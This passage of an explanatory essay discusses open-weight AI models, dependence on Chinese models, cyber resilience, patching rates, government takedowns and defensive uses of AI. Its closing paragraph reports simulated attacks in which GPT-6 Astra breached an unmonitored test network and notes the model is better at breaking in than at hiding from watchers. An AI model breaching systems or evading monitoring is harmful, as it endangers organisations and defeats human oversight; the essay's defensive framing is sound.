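Users of an open-weight model can be cut off less abruptly than users of a hosted one. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off its models now but is making clear that it can. If it did, DoorDash could keep running the copies of Chinese models it already has and would lose only future versions. A European company that relied on Fable 5, a hosted model, lost access overnight in June. The National Law Review reports that President Macron of France complained that month about Washington's ability to "turn off the switch".

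Reducing dependence on Chinese models can conflict with preventing misuse. If the American open-weight initiative succeeds, it will reduce dependence on China by giving everyone, including criminals, another strong model. Just Security argues that stopping American developers from publishing weights would push universities, start-ups and governments around the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. The initiative's shared testing facilities can partly resolve this conflict, provided developers have to use them before publication and a bad result can stop the release.

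### Resilience

In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action, warning that AI was accelerating "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". Uren explains that AI lets less skilled people carry out attacks and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, so organisations need to be ready. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 at home.

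Resilience works against a modified model, a stolen one or a human hacker, and nobody has to know which one the attacker is using. How much a defender gains from the months before an ability spreads depends on how fast repairs happen. If organisations fix a share r of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, the share still vulnerable after T months is

(1 − r)ᵀ

Suppose hospitals fix 20% of their remaining vulnerable machines each month and an open-weight model matches the closed frontier after four months. About 41% of the machines would still be vulnerable when it arrives, compared with 17% if the lag were eight months. Hospitals can't control how quickly Zhipu or Meta publishes, but they could also reach 17% in four months by completing two months' repairs each month.

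Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with hacking skills like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, so defenders may have between a month and a year to prepare. In that time, a software supplier could use the best closed model it can get to find flaws in its own products, fix the worst ones first, and get patches to customers faster. A hospital could disconnect machines that nobody can patch and practise restoring its records from backups.

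Some owners will never do this work, and governments sometimes do it for them. Uren reports that Canada's intelligence service obtained a warrant in June to remove malicious software from Canadian routers, servers and other devices without waiting for their owners. In Operation Endgame, Dutch police cleaned 14,971 websites that criminals were using to spread malware. These cases show that authorities can repair other people's machines on a large scale, though the figures don't show how many attacks this prevented. The power is also intrusive, and the warrant the Canadian service needed is a sensible limit on it.

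In an article on defensive AI, the International Center for Law and Economics recommends paying more attention to the places where AI connects to real systems, such as cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. The shop's one-day hold on refunds is this kind of control.

### Open models in defence

Open-weight models also help defenders. Uren points to researchers who use them to find software flaws even though stronger closed models exist. The June directive took Anthropic's models away from defenders as well as potential attackers. In an open letter quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, critics called this dangerous because Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. A security team with its own copy of GLM-5.2 could have kept working.

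That is a reason to keep some good models open, but it does not show that each new release helps defenders more than attackers, because hospitals still adapt more slowly than gangs. Closed models can also provide some of the benefit. In June, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a project to improve the security of open-source software. If users install its fixes, they will be protected even without access to OpenAI's models.

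The best evidence that stronger defences work comes from simulated attacks. GPT-6 Astra could not breach Irregular's fully hardened targets, but it got through UK AISI's Zero Energy network, where nobody was watching for intruders. Since the model is much better at breaking in than at hiding, a company that has installed its security patches and can afford only one more improvement may do best to pay someone to watch the network.
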